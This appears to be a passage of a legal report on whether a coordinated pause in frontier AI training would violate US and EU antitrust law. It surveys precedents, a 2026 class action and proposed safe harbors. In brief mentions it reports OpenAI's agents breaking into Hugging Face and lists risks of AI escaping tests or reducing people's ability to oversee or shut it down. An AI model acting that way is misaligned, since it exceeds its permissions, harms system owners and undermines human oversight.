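The legal basis was Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph bans agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states, such as agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The treaty mentions technical development explicitly, whereas American lawyers have to argue about whether a pause on AI training counts as a limit on output.

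Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching a firm agreement. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors can be enough to establish one. If the purpose of an arrangement is to restrict competition, the Commission doesn't have to prove that it had any effect.

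This weakened Volkswagen's defense. The company objected that the engineers' plans had never been carried out, so customers had lost nothing, and that the Commission had never punished this kind of cooperation. BMW said that the talks hadn't influenced its decisions about its cars. All three companies nevertheless admitted taking part and settled. The Commission's earlier cartel decisions had involved matters such as prices or the division of markets, so it agreed that the case was new and cut the fines by 20%. AI developers could not expect the same discount, because the precedent now exists.

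The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were lawful. They could agree on a standard shape for the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and jointly develop software to control the dose. By analogy, AI developers could probably agree on how to run and report a safety test, but agreeing to cap their models' capabilities would be much closer to what the Commission punished.

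EU antitrust law applies to American companies when their agreements affect customers in Europe, as a pause by OpenAI and Anthropic would. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide annual sales, so a developer with sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $5 billion.

### Could a pause qualify for the EU exemption?

Article 101(3) allows an otherwise illegal agreement if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable, and the agreement must not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

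The most encouraging precedent for AI developers is the European Commission's January 2000 decision on washing machines, known as *CECED* after the manufacturers' association. In the late 1990s, manufacturers that together made more than 90% of the washing machines sold in the EU agreed to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient ones, which accounted for roughly a tenth of sales. The agreement limited production and reduced customers' choice, but the Commission exempted it. The Commission calculated that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, and that the benefit to society from reduced pollution was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.

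An AI pause has the same basic purpose, since competitors would stop making the most harmful version of their product. AI developers could also argue that consumers would receive a fair share of the benefit, because every Claude or ChatGPT subscriber could be harmed by an AI catastrophe. But the Commission could measure how much electricity a washing machine used, whereas the developers would have to persuade it that an uncertain danger was large and that the pause would reduce it.

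The condition that an agreement not eliminate competition is probably harder to meet. After the washing machine agreement, manufacturers still competed on price, reliability and features, and could make machines as efficient as they liked. If every frontier developer stopped training, they could still compete on the price of existing models but not on building more capable ones, which is the main way they compete now. A short pause limited to models that had failed a particular test would be more likely to meet the condition than a general six-month halt.

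The manufacturers also had the Commission's written approval. Since 2004, companies have normally had to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, so AI developers would bear the risk of being wrong.

### Four carmakers and California

In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with California to cut their new cars' greenhouse gas emissions by 3.7% a year from the 2022 to the 2026 models. The Trump administration was proposing to freeze the federal standards at their 2020 level, so the companies were promising to sell cleaner cars than federal law might soon require.

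The following month, the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into whether the four companies had agreed with one another, as well as with the state, to meet the stricter standard. If so, they might have agreed not to compete by selling the cheaper or more powerful cars that the weaker standard would allow. Makan Delrahim, who ran the department's antitrust division, argued in *USA Today* that a popular goal doesn't excuse collusion.

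The carmakers said they wanted predictable rules and had negotiated with a regulator to get them. Negotiating with a regulator also gave them legal defenses that ordinary competitors lack. When the arrangement became final in August 2020, California signed a separate agreement with each company.

The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without suing anyone. That June, John Elias, a career official in the antitrust division, told Congress that the division's leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The department denied that politics had played a part.

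The department never explained its decision in a court filing, so the case gives little guidance on the law. But it suggests that a safety agreement can attract an investigation when the government dislikes its aim. Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" two days after Amodei published his essay in September 2026, so AI developers have some reason to worry about such an investigation.

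### The class action against the AI companies

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in federal court in the Northern District of California on September 18, 2026 (*Buist v. Anthropic*). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. Each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all paying US subscribers to these services.

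They accuse the companies of violating section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The alleged harm is that a subscription is worth less if the model behind it improves more slowly than it would have under competition. They are asking for a jury trial, treble damages and an injunction forbidding the companies to carry out the agreement.

The plaintiffs complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by settling the matter among themselves. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and according to Huamani, they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

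Stan reports that the evidence consists entirely of press reports and executives' public statements, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs see an offer and acceptance in the exchange of September 12. Three days later, they note, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They also cite the July staff petition, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

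No ruling or settlement had been reported by early December 2026. The companies' usual next step is to ask the judge to dismiss the case.

### Can an essay and its replies be an agreement?

An agreement doesn't have to be secret, written or even spoken to break American antitrust law. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court asked for evidence of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". The companies therefore can't defend themselves just by saying they acted in public.

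The executives' statements weaken the plaintiffs' case. Amodei called for common limits on the rate of progress but didn't name a rate, a starting date or a model that anyone should delay. Altman's clearest promise was to admit embedded evaluators, which a company can do without slowing down. Even if the exchange was an offer and an acceptance, OpenAI most clearly accepted inspection. A judge could reasonably find that the executives had agreed there was a problem without agreeing on what each company would do about it.

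Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs than the essay, because it shows that three of the companies had been talking privately. The plaintiffs may have a strong case if the companies discussed release dates or training plans, but probably not if they discussed how to test models for dangerous capabilities. The statement doesn't mention xAI, so the case against that company depends more on Elon Musk's public agreement with Amodei.

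Two airline cases show how judges have treated public statements. In October 2008, the head of AirTran told investors that his airline would seriously consider charging for a first checked bag if Delta did. Delta announced a fee about two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued in 2009, and a judge let the case go ahead. But in 2017, after the two sides had spent years collecting documents and testimony, the court ruled for the airlines because the evidence was as consistent with independent decisions as with an agreement. An appeals court agreed.

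The other airline case is closer to a slowdown. In 2015, passengers accused American, Delta, Southwest and United of agreeing to limit how many seats they offered, partly because their executives had publicly praised "capacity discipline." The judge also refused to dismiss this case. Southwest settled for $15 million and American for $45 million, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2023, the judge declined to rule for Delta and United before a trial.

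In both cases the airlines had already done what the passengers accused them of planning. The AI plaintiffs, by contrast, sued six days after Amodei's essay was published, when none of the four companies had visibly slowed down in response. Google and Anthropic released several stronger models that autumn. An agreement can be illegal before anyone carries it out, but it is harder to infer that one exists when the companies keep competing.

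Later events may help the plaintiffs, who could amend their complaint to include Anthropic's six-week delay of its next training run or OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But each company gave a safety reason that doesn't depend on its rivals. If Google now announced a similar delay, it would have good reason to record why.

In Europe, public statements might be somewhat riskier, because EU law also prohibits concerted practices, which require less than an agreement. The Court of Justice ruled in the *Wood Pulp* case in 1993 that producers hadn't broken the law by announcing their prices to customers each quarter. But in 2016, the Commission persuaded 14 container shipping companies to change how they announced price increases, because it feared they were using the announcements to test one another's intentions. The cases differed largely in whether customers could use the information.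 Customers could plan around a statement that Anthropic's next model will arrive six weeks late, but a call for rivals to slow down would mainly be useful to those rivals.

### What have subscribers lost?

Private plaintiffs who want damages must show that the agreement cost them something. A subscriber paying $20 a month spent about $4 between Amodei's essay and the lawsuit. If the alleged agreement had already made the service 10% less valuable, the loss would be 40 cents, or $1.20 after trebling. The plaintiffs could claim a larger loss by dating the agreement to July, or by counting losses after they sued.

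The releases that autumn make such losses hard to prove, because Anthropic's subscribers got the record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 less than two months after the lawsuit began.

The plaintiffs can legitimately reply that the models would have improved faster without an agreement. But AI has been speeding up its own development, so the past rate of progress is a poor guide to what unrestrained competition would have produced. An economist would need another comparison, such as internal schedules from before September that showed a model arriving earlier than it did.

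The plaintiffs' request for an injunction is easier to support than their claims for past damages, because they only need to show that the agreement threatens to harm them. They could lose every damages claim and still obtain an order against a future slowdown. The companies would then have to argue that they never agreed to slow down, which would be difficult for executives who want the public to believe that they did.

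Some subscribers may never reach a jury, because OpenAI's consumer terms have required customers to take most disputes to private arbitration and give up class actions. That defense failed in a separate case, in which ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of harming OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a California federal judge refused to send the users' claims to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim.

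### Holding back a danger instead of a safeguard

The carmakers in the 1969 and 2021 cases were accused of delaying equipment that would have made their products less harmful. More competition would have meant cleaner air, so the authorities could protect competition and public health at the same time. Developers that agree to pause AI training would instead be delaying the product they consider dangerous, and if they are right about the danger, more competition would make the public less safe.

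That is a strong moral distinction, but its legal value depends on where the case is heard. An American judge who follows the engineers' case would treat it as an argument to make to Congress. The European Commission can consider it under Article 101(3), as the washing machine decision shows. The California inquiry is the nearest American comparison because the carmakers had allegedly agreed to hold back dirtier cars, but no court had to decide whether that excused them.

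The distinction is also harder to draw in AI than in cars, because a new model can be both a hazard and a safeguard. It may be better both at helping an attacker break into a hospital's computers and at finding the flaws before the attacker does. It may also follow its developer's instructions more reliably than the model it replaces. A halt on all training would delay these safety improvements too, so a plaintiff's lawyer could describe it in much the same way as the carmakers' alleged agreement to delay exhaust controls.

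Developers could reduce this problem by pausing only the training that makes models more capable, leaving each company free to improve its safeguards and advertise them. They would also need to treat any common safety standard as a minimum. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test every model for at least 30 days, either could test for 60 and tell customers about it. If they agreed to test for no more than 30 days, they would be doing what the German carmakers did with their AdBlue tanks.

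## Does it matter whether the government orders, requests or merely permits the halt?

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all stop training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP on January 1 and start again on July 1. Their customers wait up to six months longer for better models, whoever decided on the halt, but the companies' liability under section 1 of the Sherman Act depends heavily on who decided. They are almost certainly safe if Congress ordered the halt, but probably not if they arranged it themselves and a senior official told them it was a good idea.

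### When the law requires the companies to stop

The most useful precedent is a rent control ordinance that voters in Berkeley, California, passed in 1980. It capped rents on about 23,000 homes at their level at the end of May that year, and a board of appointed commissioners decided on any increases. Landlords who charged more risked fines, lawsuits from tenants and, if they did so willfully, criminal penalties. A group of landlords argued that the ordinance conflicted with the Sherman Act because it fixed prices across the city.

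In *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted much of the landlords' economic argument against the city's rent limits. If landlords had agreed among themselves to hold down rents, they would have broken the law, even if they had done it out of concern for their tenants, and the effect on the market would have been much the same as that of the city's limits. But section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and these landlords hadn't made one, because the city had imposed the limits on them. The Court added that competitors don't become conspirators merely because they all have to obey the same rule.

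That reasoning closely fits an industry-wide order. If Congress tells the five developers to stop for six months, each can obey without agreeing to anything with the others. The government can also inspect their data centers and fine anyone who cheats, whereas in a private pact the same inspections and fines would help prove a conspiracy. This difference is the strongest legal reason to prefer an order. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

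Companies that obeyed the order would have a good defense even if it turned out to be invalid, because a company that stops for fear of a penalty hasn't agreed with its rivals. No court examined the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, but one could have found it invalid. The companies' defense would be weaker if the penalty was trivial or they had secretly written the order themselves. In *Fisher*, the Court noted that "substantial sanctions" backed the rent limits, and it warned that an official scheme can conceal a private one.

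The government also has to make the important decisions itself. Louisiana once let liquor distributors set minimum retail prices and enforce them even against shops that had never agreed to them. In *Schwegmann Bros. v. Calvert Distillers* (1951), the Supreme Court held that two distributors who did this had violated section 1. State law made the prices enforceable, but the distributors had chosen them. *Fisher* calls such an arrangement a "hybrid" restraint.

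A halt required by a state would raise an antitrust problem if the state let the five developers choose the threshold or vote on when to resume, because it would be enforcing the companies' own decision about how much to restrict their output. Congress has more freedom than a state because it can make exceptions to its own antitrust laws, but courts expect it to do so clearly. It would be simpler for a regulator to consult the companies and then set the threshold and the dates itself.

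An order also protects only the conduct it requires. If it halts training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the companies privately agree to stop runs above 10²⁵ as well, they have no defense for the additional restriction.

### When officials ask for a halt or approve of one

In the 1930s, American oil companies learned that official encouragement isn't a defense to antitrust charges. After prospectors discovered an enormous oil field in East Texas in 1930, crude oil at one point sold for 10 to 15 cents a barrel. Small refiners with nowhere to store their gasoline had to sell it for whatever they could get. In 1933, Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let industries restrict competition if the president approved their plans.

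The official in charge of the oil industry's code told an industry committee that its task was to stabilize the business "upon a profitable basis". He approved four programs that let large companies buy surplus gasoline, but these didn't work well. In early 1935, the large companies began buying surplus gasoline under their own arrangement, without formal approval.

The government prosecuted oil companies for fixing prices through coordinated gasoline purchases, and a jury convicted both companies and individuals. The defendants wanted to show that federal officials had encouraged the purchases. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was irrelevant, even if government employees had "winked at" the program. Congress had specified how to obtain immunity, and the companies hadn't followed that procedure. If an official's informal approval were enough,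 people without authority from Congress would be setting national policy.

Suppose the White House invites the heads of the five AI developers to a meeting and asks them to stop for six months, and they all agree. They have agreed in front of one another to restrict output, even if the president supports it. That support makes a Justice Department lawsuit unlikely while that president is in office, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue, because the White House can't waive their rights.

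OpenAI took much less antitrust risk in June 2026 when it agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6, because it was one company answering a request about its own product. Officials could keep some of that protection in an industry-wide halt by asking each developer separately to decide alone, but only if the companies really did so. If each agreed on condition that the other four did, the arrangement would resemble the film distributors' conspiracy in *Interstate Circuit*.

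A request can also amount to an order. After what had just happened to Anthropic over Fable 5, OpenAI could plausibly have said that it had no real choice. *Fisher* supports this argument if the threatened penalty is serious, but *Socony-Vacuum* weakens it if the officials had no legal power to demand a halt. A cautious company would therefore ask the officials for a written order that states their legal authority, and even executives who want to stop may prefer an order to a request.

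In *Socony-Vacuum*, the Court also said that even a proper approval would not have lasted beyond the law that authorized it. The Recovery Act ended in June 1935, but the companies kept buying gasoline well into 1936. Similarly, if a six-month halt order expires on June 30 and the five developers agree to extend the halt through July because their safety work isn't finished, they lose the order's protection on July 1.

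### When a state gets involved

Under the state-action doctrine, a state can sometimes protect companies from federal antitrust law. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California program that restricted raisin sales to keep prices up. The Court reasoned that Congress hadn't meant the Sherman Act to prevent states from regulating their own economies. California shipped more than 90% of its raisins out of state, so a state program can qualify even if most of the affected customers live in other states, as most AI subscribers would.

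Private companies get this protection only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises what the companies do. The U.S. Supreme Court set out both conditions in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), a case about a California law that required wine merchants to charge the resale prices that producers had set. The Court found that the policy was clear enough, but that California enforced the producers' prices without reviewing whether they were reasonable, so the arrangement had no immunity.

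Official status doesn't remove the need for state supervision. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of whom had to be practicing dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 letters telling people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth or selling whitening products. In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the board because practicing dentists controlled it and nobody in the state government had supervised the campaign. A supervisor must have the power to veto or change a decision, must review its substance rather than merely have the chance to, and must not compete in the market.

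The letter that state legislators sent to AI developers on September 3, 2026, offers no protection from antitrust law. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on every frontier developer to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate together and third parties could verify. The appeal followed the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

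Five legislators writing on their own behalf can't set policy for New York, Illinois or California, whose legislatures have 510 members in total. A developer might still have taken the letter as official permission, because the signatories were the lead sponsors of AI safety laws in those states. The letter also didn't provide for state supervision. The companies would write the terms, and the legislators didn't ask any state official to review or reject them. The signatories argued that AI was advancing too fast for government, so the companies should act first. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, one of the signatories, stressed that the pact would not replace government action, but the state-action doctrine requires the government to set the policy first and the companies to carry it out.

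The letter could even make a lawsuit slightly easier to win. Like the cinema manager's letters in *Interstate Circuit*, it openly put one proposal to all the competitors. If the five companies had stopped together a few weeks later, a plaintiff could have argued that they were accepting the letter's invitation.

To protect a six-month halt, California would have to pass a law stating that it wants supervised pauses to replace competition in frontier training. It would also need an official who examined the evidence for this particular halt and could refuse it or cut it to three months. A panel made up mostly of the developers' own scientists would itself need state supervision, as the dental board did. If California ordered the companies to stop, it could rely on *Fisher* instead and wouldn't have to meet the two conditions.

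Congress could block the state route. In July 2026, a coalition of state lawmakers warned that a draft federal bill would override state laws on the development of any AI model without replacing them with a federal framework, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*.

### When federal regulation takes over

Companies may also escape an antitrust suit, even if Congress hasn't written an exemption, when a federal regulator already controls the conduct closely enough. Courts call this implied immunity and grant it reluctantly.

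The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007). Investors had accused investment banks of conspiring over how they sold newly issued shares. Banks normally work together on such sales under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Court ended the suit by a vote of seven to one, fearing that antitrust juries and the SEC would give the banks "conflicting guidance", as the New York Times reported. The banks won even though the SEC disapproved of much of the alleged conduct, because the line between lawful and unlawful cooperation was so fine that banks might have avoided lawful cooperation too.

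The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, later relied on *Billing* to dismiss another antitrust claim. It restated the questions a court should ask: whether the conduct is central to what the regulator oversees, whether the regulator has clear power over it and uses that power, and whether antitrust suits would conflict with the regulation.

If the five AI developers had agreed to stop in 2026, they could not have cited a regulator's authority for the halt. The framework under Executive Order 14409 was voluntary, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whose analysis ran through June 2026, still described federal AI legislation as a goal.

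The answer could change if Congress required a license for every large training run. Suppose the licensing agency called the five developers together, negotiated a six-month halt with them and checked that they complied. A jury that treated those meetings as a conspiracy would be punishing the companies for cooperating with their regulator, which is close to the conflict in *Billing*. An argument based on *Billing* would help the companies most if the agency had overseen the halt without formally ordering it.

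Congress could also rule out this defense. When it opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, it included a clause saying the law didn't alter the antitrust laws. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the clause prevented implied immunity. Developers hoping to rely on a future AI licensing law would need to check it for a similar clause.

### Asking for a halt without starting one

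The five developers can jointly ask the government to stop them, even though they are not allowed to agree among themselves to stop. The legal protection for such requests comes from a lawsuit between trucking companies and railroads in Pennsylvania. In the early 1950s, the railroads hired a public relations firm to turn voters and officials against heavy trucks. The firm passed off much of the railroads' propaganda as the opinions of independent groups. The governor vetoed a bill that would have helped the truckers, and the truckers sued under the Sherman Act.

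In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the railroads, holding that competitors may join together to seek a law, even one that would restrict competition and harm their rivals. The Court reasoned that people often ask for laws that would benefit them, and that a government that couldn't hear from them would lose a valuable source of information. It called the railroads' deception reprehensible but held that it didn't violate the Sherman Act. The main exception is a "sham", in which a company pretends to seek government action in order to interfere directly with a competitor's business. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended the protection to requests made to executive officials, and lawyers now call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

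Under this doctrine, the five developers could draft a halt bill together, advertise for it and lobby Congress as a group. This would be lawful even if the leader supported the bill mainly to preserve its lead. But a court can admit a protected petition as evidence of what the companies wanted, so a joint campaign for a halt could hurt their defense if they all stopped before Congress acted.

A 1983 strike by lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC, shows the limit of the protection. The lawyers earned $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it. They lobbied for more, and the mayor was sympathetic but said there was no money. About 100 of them then resolved to take no new cases after September 6 unless their pay rose. About 90% of the lawyers who regularly did this work joined the boycott, and within ten days officials feared that the court system would collapse. Two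 weeks after the boycott began, the city council unanimously raised the rate to $35.

The Federal Trade Commission charged the lawyers' association with an illegal boycott. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the lobbying and publicity were lawful but the stoppage wasn't. Unlike the railroads, which had asked for a law that would restrict competition, the lawyers had restricted competition themselves to get a law passed. The Court was willing to assume that the old rates were too low and that defendants had benefited from the increase. It also quoted its earlier warning in *Allied Tube* that companies might otherwise claim immunity for output restrictions meant to "spur legislative action". A joint halt intended to push Congress into regulating AI would be an output restriction of this kind.

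AI developers could reply that they would be giving up revenue for public safety, whereas the lawyers wanted more money. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Court protected a boycott for a public cause, in which Black residents of a Mississippi county refused to shop at white-owned stores until they received equal treatment. But those boycotters were customers who had nothing to gain from weaker competition among the stores. The five developers would be competitors, and each would save the cost of a training run and face less pressure from the other four. A plaintiff would call that a financial benefit, whatever the companies' motives. The developers' argument is better than the lawyers' was, but relying on it for a six-month halt would be risky.

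Suppose the companies petition Congress on January 1, and Congress orders a halt that begins on May 1. They are safe from antitrust claims for halting from May onward. From January through April, each company may stop on its own, but if they agree to stop together, subscribers can seek damages for those four months even though Congress later adopted the same policy. *What encompasses petitioning?*, a chapter in a legal handbook on the doctrine, cites an appeals court's ruling that companies are not protected when they adopt an industry's anticompetitive standard before the government does.

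A settlement with the government may be an exception. In 1998, the largest cigarette companies settled lawsuits by 46 states, and a wholesaler later claimed that the settlement worked like a price-fixing cartel. The appeals court in *A.D. Bedell v. Philip Morris* (2001) denied the companies state-action immunity because the states weren't supervising their prices. But it protected them under Noerr-Pennington, treating negotiating a settlement with the states as a form of petitioning. If state attorneys general sued the five AI developers over unsafe training and settled in return for a six-month halt, the developers could make the same argument. Other appeals courts wouldn't have to accept it, and the states would first need a genuine case to settle.

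### Companies can still fight the order

An industry-wide order takes away a company's best legal excuse for refusing to stop, but the company can still try to overturn the order. Berkeley's landlords challenged rent control twice. The California Supreme Court struck down the city's 1972 plan because it gave landlords no adequate way to contest unfairly low rents. The city's 1980 ordinance added the missing procedures and survived. A halt order would be more likely to survive if it gave companies a fast way to argue that a particular training run should be exempt.

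A developer could also argue that the agency had no power to stop training, or that it had skipped the steps the law requires before it makes a rule. A full lawsuit would probably last longer than a six-month halt, so the developer would first try to get a judge to suspend the order while the case continued.

A lawsuit by one company could leave an industry-wide order binding only its rivals. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't block a government policy for people who haven't sued, though it left open whether they can set aside an agency's rule for everyone. If xAI sued alone and won a suspension that covered only itself, it could resume training while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta stayed bound. Companies that had accepted the halt because it covered all their rivals would have good reason to sue as well. The government could reduce this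 risk by asking for a quick appeal, or by writing the order so that it is suspended for every company if a court suspends it for one.

The five companies could also challenge the order together, because Noerr-Pennington covers lawsuits as well as lobbying. But if a judge struck down the order, antitrust law would not let them cooperate to continue the halt. Each company would have to decide for itself whether to start training again.

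## Which safe harbors exist, and which have been proposed?

A safe harbor is a rule that protects defined conduct from some or all antitrust liability if companies meet stated conditions. American law has several for competitors that need to work together, but none clearly covers an agreement to stop training AI models. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would cover such an agreement, although its sponsors have presented it mostly as a way to stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

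Suppose the five developers in the earlier example want to agree on the same six-month halt without a government order. A useful safe harbor would have to cover that agreement and protect them from everyone who could sue, including state attorneys general and subscribers seeking treble damages.

### Asking the government first

Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance how it would treat a plan. The department responds with a business review letter, which says that it doesn't presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead points out that a favorable letter describes only present intentions, so the department can still sue later. A favorable letter protects more dependably against criminal charges, since the department, according to its regulations, has never prosecuted a company that had fully disclosed its plan. But the letter doesn't bind the FTC,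 the states or private plaintiffs.

The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. It can withdraw one, but it won't then take action against a company that relied on the opinion in good faith and promptly stops the conduct. An opinion doesn't protect the company from anyone else.

According to Just Security, both procedures often take months, which is too slow if a company has just discovered a dangerous capability. The agencies can act much faster when they want to. In March 2020, they promised to answer requests related to Covid-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. By early April, the Justice Department had cleared a plan by medical distributors to coordinate supplies of protective equipment, and in July it let six drug companies share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments.

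Those plans were meant to get more supplies to patients, whereas a halt would keep a product from customers. Even if the department approved the five developers' plan, a subscriber could still sue. Felstead suggests that AI companies haven't asked for a letter partly because the department might decline to state its intentions, leaving them more uncertain and more afraid of an investigation. The department is more likely to issue a favorable letter for a smaller plan, such as three weeks of joint testing before a release.

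### Joint research and cyber threats

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects competitors that do research together. Congress passed it in 1984, after companies complained that the threat of antitrust suits was discouraging joint research, and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason instead of condemning it per se. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. In the earlier example of a pause that cost subscribers $120 million, this limit would reduce the damages from $360 million to $120 million.

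But a pause probably wouldn't qualify. The act covers activities such as testing prototypes and exchanging research information. It excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets or provides its products, and Felstead thinks this may rule out development pauses. The act also generally excludes agreements that restrict participants' other research, except to protect confidential information. This exclusion fits a training halt more closely, because the agreement would stop a company such as OpenAI from training its own next model.

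The act also protects organizations that write technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them. This protection therefore wouldn't cover AI companies that agreed to pause when a model fails a published test, even if the test were written as a technical standard. The Frontier Model Forum would also have trouble qualifying. A protected organization must be open, balance the interests of those affected and allow appeals, but the Forum's members are all large technology companies and xAI isn't one of them.

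Congress created a broader exemption for cybersecurity. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that companies were reluctant to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent such sharing, but according to Just Security, enough doubt remained that Congress legislated the following year. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange signs of an attack, defensive measures or help with a threat. The exemption protects them from private lawsuits as well as government enforcement.

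After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could probably have relied on this act to tell Google how they did it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in reading the act to cover certain safety research too. But the act covers only sharing information and assistance, so it wouldn't protect an agreement between OpenAI and Google to stop training.

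The exemption is also temporary. It lapsed on October 1, 2025. Congress revived it that November and, early in 2026, extended it to September 30, 2026. It covers information shared after that date only if Congress renews it again. Information that companies shared while the act was in force remains protected.

### Agreements that officials supervise

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Cold War, comes closer than any other existing law to covering a pause. It lets the president bring companies together to make voluntary agreements that "help provide for the national defense", a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. A company that follows an approved agreement has a defense against federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones.

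In return, the companies must let officials chair their meetings and keep a full transcript. The attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 during the Covid-19 pandemic. In August 2020, it put into effect an agreement that let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate under its supervision. The first detailed plan, for protective equipment, followed in December, almost nine months after the president declared a national emergency. Section 708 gave companies stronger protection than the Justice Department's review letters but took much longer, since the department issued its first pandemic letters within weeks.

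A president could try to use section 708 for the six-month halt by arguing that a model able to break into power stations threatens national defense. Agreements under the law don't have to increase supply, though governments have mainly used it to secure things they need, such as medical equipment and oil tankers. The attorney general would have to explain why a shorter or narrower halt wouldn't be enough, and a court might doubt that Congress meant the law to cover an agreement to stop making something. But section 708 is permanent, so a president could try this without waiting for Congress.

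Congress has explicitly let competitors discuss reducing output in at least one setting, crowded airports. Under a 2003 law (49 U.S.C. 41722), the secretary of transportation may ask airlines to meet with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about cutting flights at a severely congested airport. The FAA chairs the meeting, which is open to all scheduled airlines, and gives them its targets at least 48 hours beforehand. Each airline offers its cuts to the FAA, not to the other airlines. The FAA publishes a transcript within three business days.

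After such a meeting in August 2004, the FAA limited Chicago's O'Hare airport to 88 scheduled arrivals an hour for most of the day. It used the same procedure for Newark in 2025. Although the law contains no express antitrust exemption for these meetings, airlines are protected because they bargain with the FAA rather than one another, and the FAA turns the result into an order.

The law covers only airlines, but Congress could copy the procedure for AI. An agency might propose a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP until July 1, and each developer would tell the agency what it was willing to stop. But an AI halt would restrict competition far more than the flight cuts did, because airlines that give up a few arrivals still compete on fares and on every other route, while AI developers compete mainly by building better models.

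### The Schiff-Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on July 23, 2026. The sponsors describe it mainly as a defense against distillation (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Their one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), reports that Anthropic caught Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

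The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers much more than distillation. It would let companies share information and assistance relating to a covered AI security risk. It would also let them "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI, if the exclusive purpose is to reduce covered risks. This would allow an agreement to stop training, although the press release mentions only limits on deployment.

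A covered risk is the potential for AI to do at least one of the following:

- be stolen, distilled, developed or used by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a significant impact on security or on public health or safety;
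- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down the AI;
- improve AI capabilities autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above;
- be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

This list includes the main dangers developers have cited as reasons to slow down, such as AI agents escaping a test environment and AI speeding up its own development. A halt meant to limit job losses wouldn't qualify. Because the bill requires only the "potential" for harm, companies could agree to stop before any model had failed a test.

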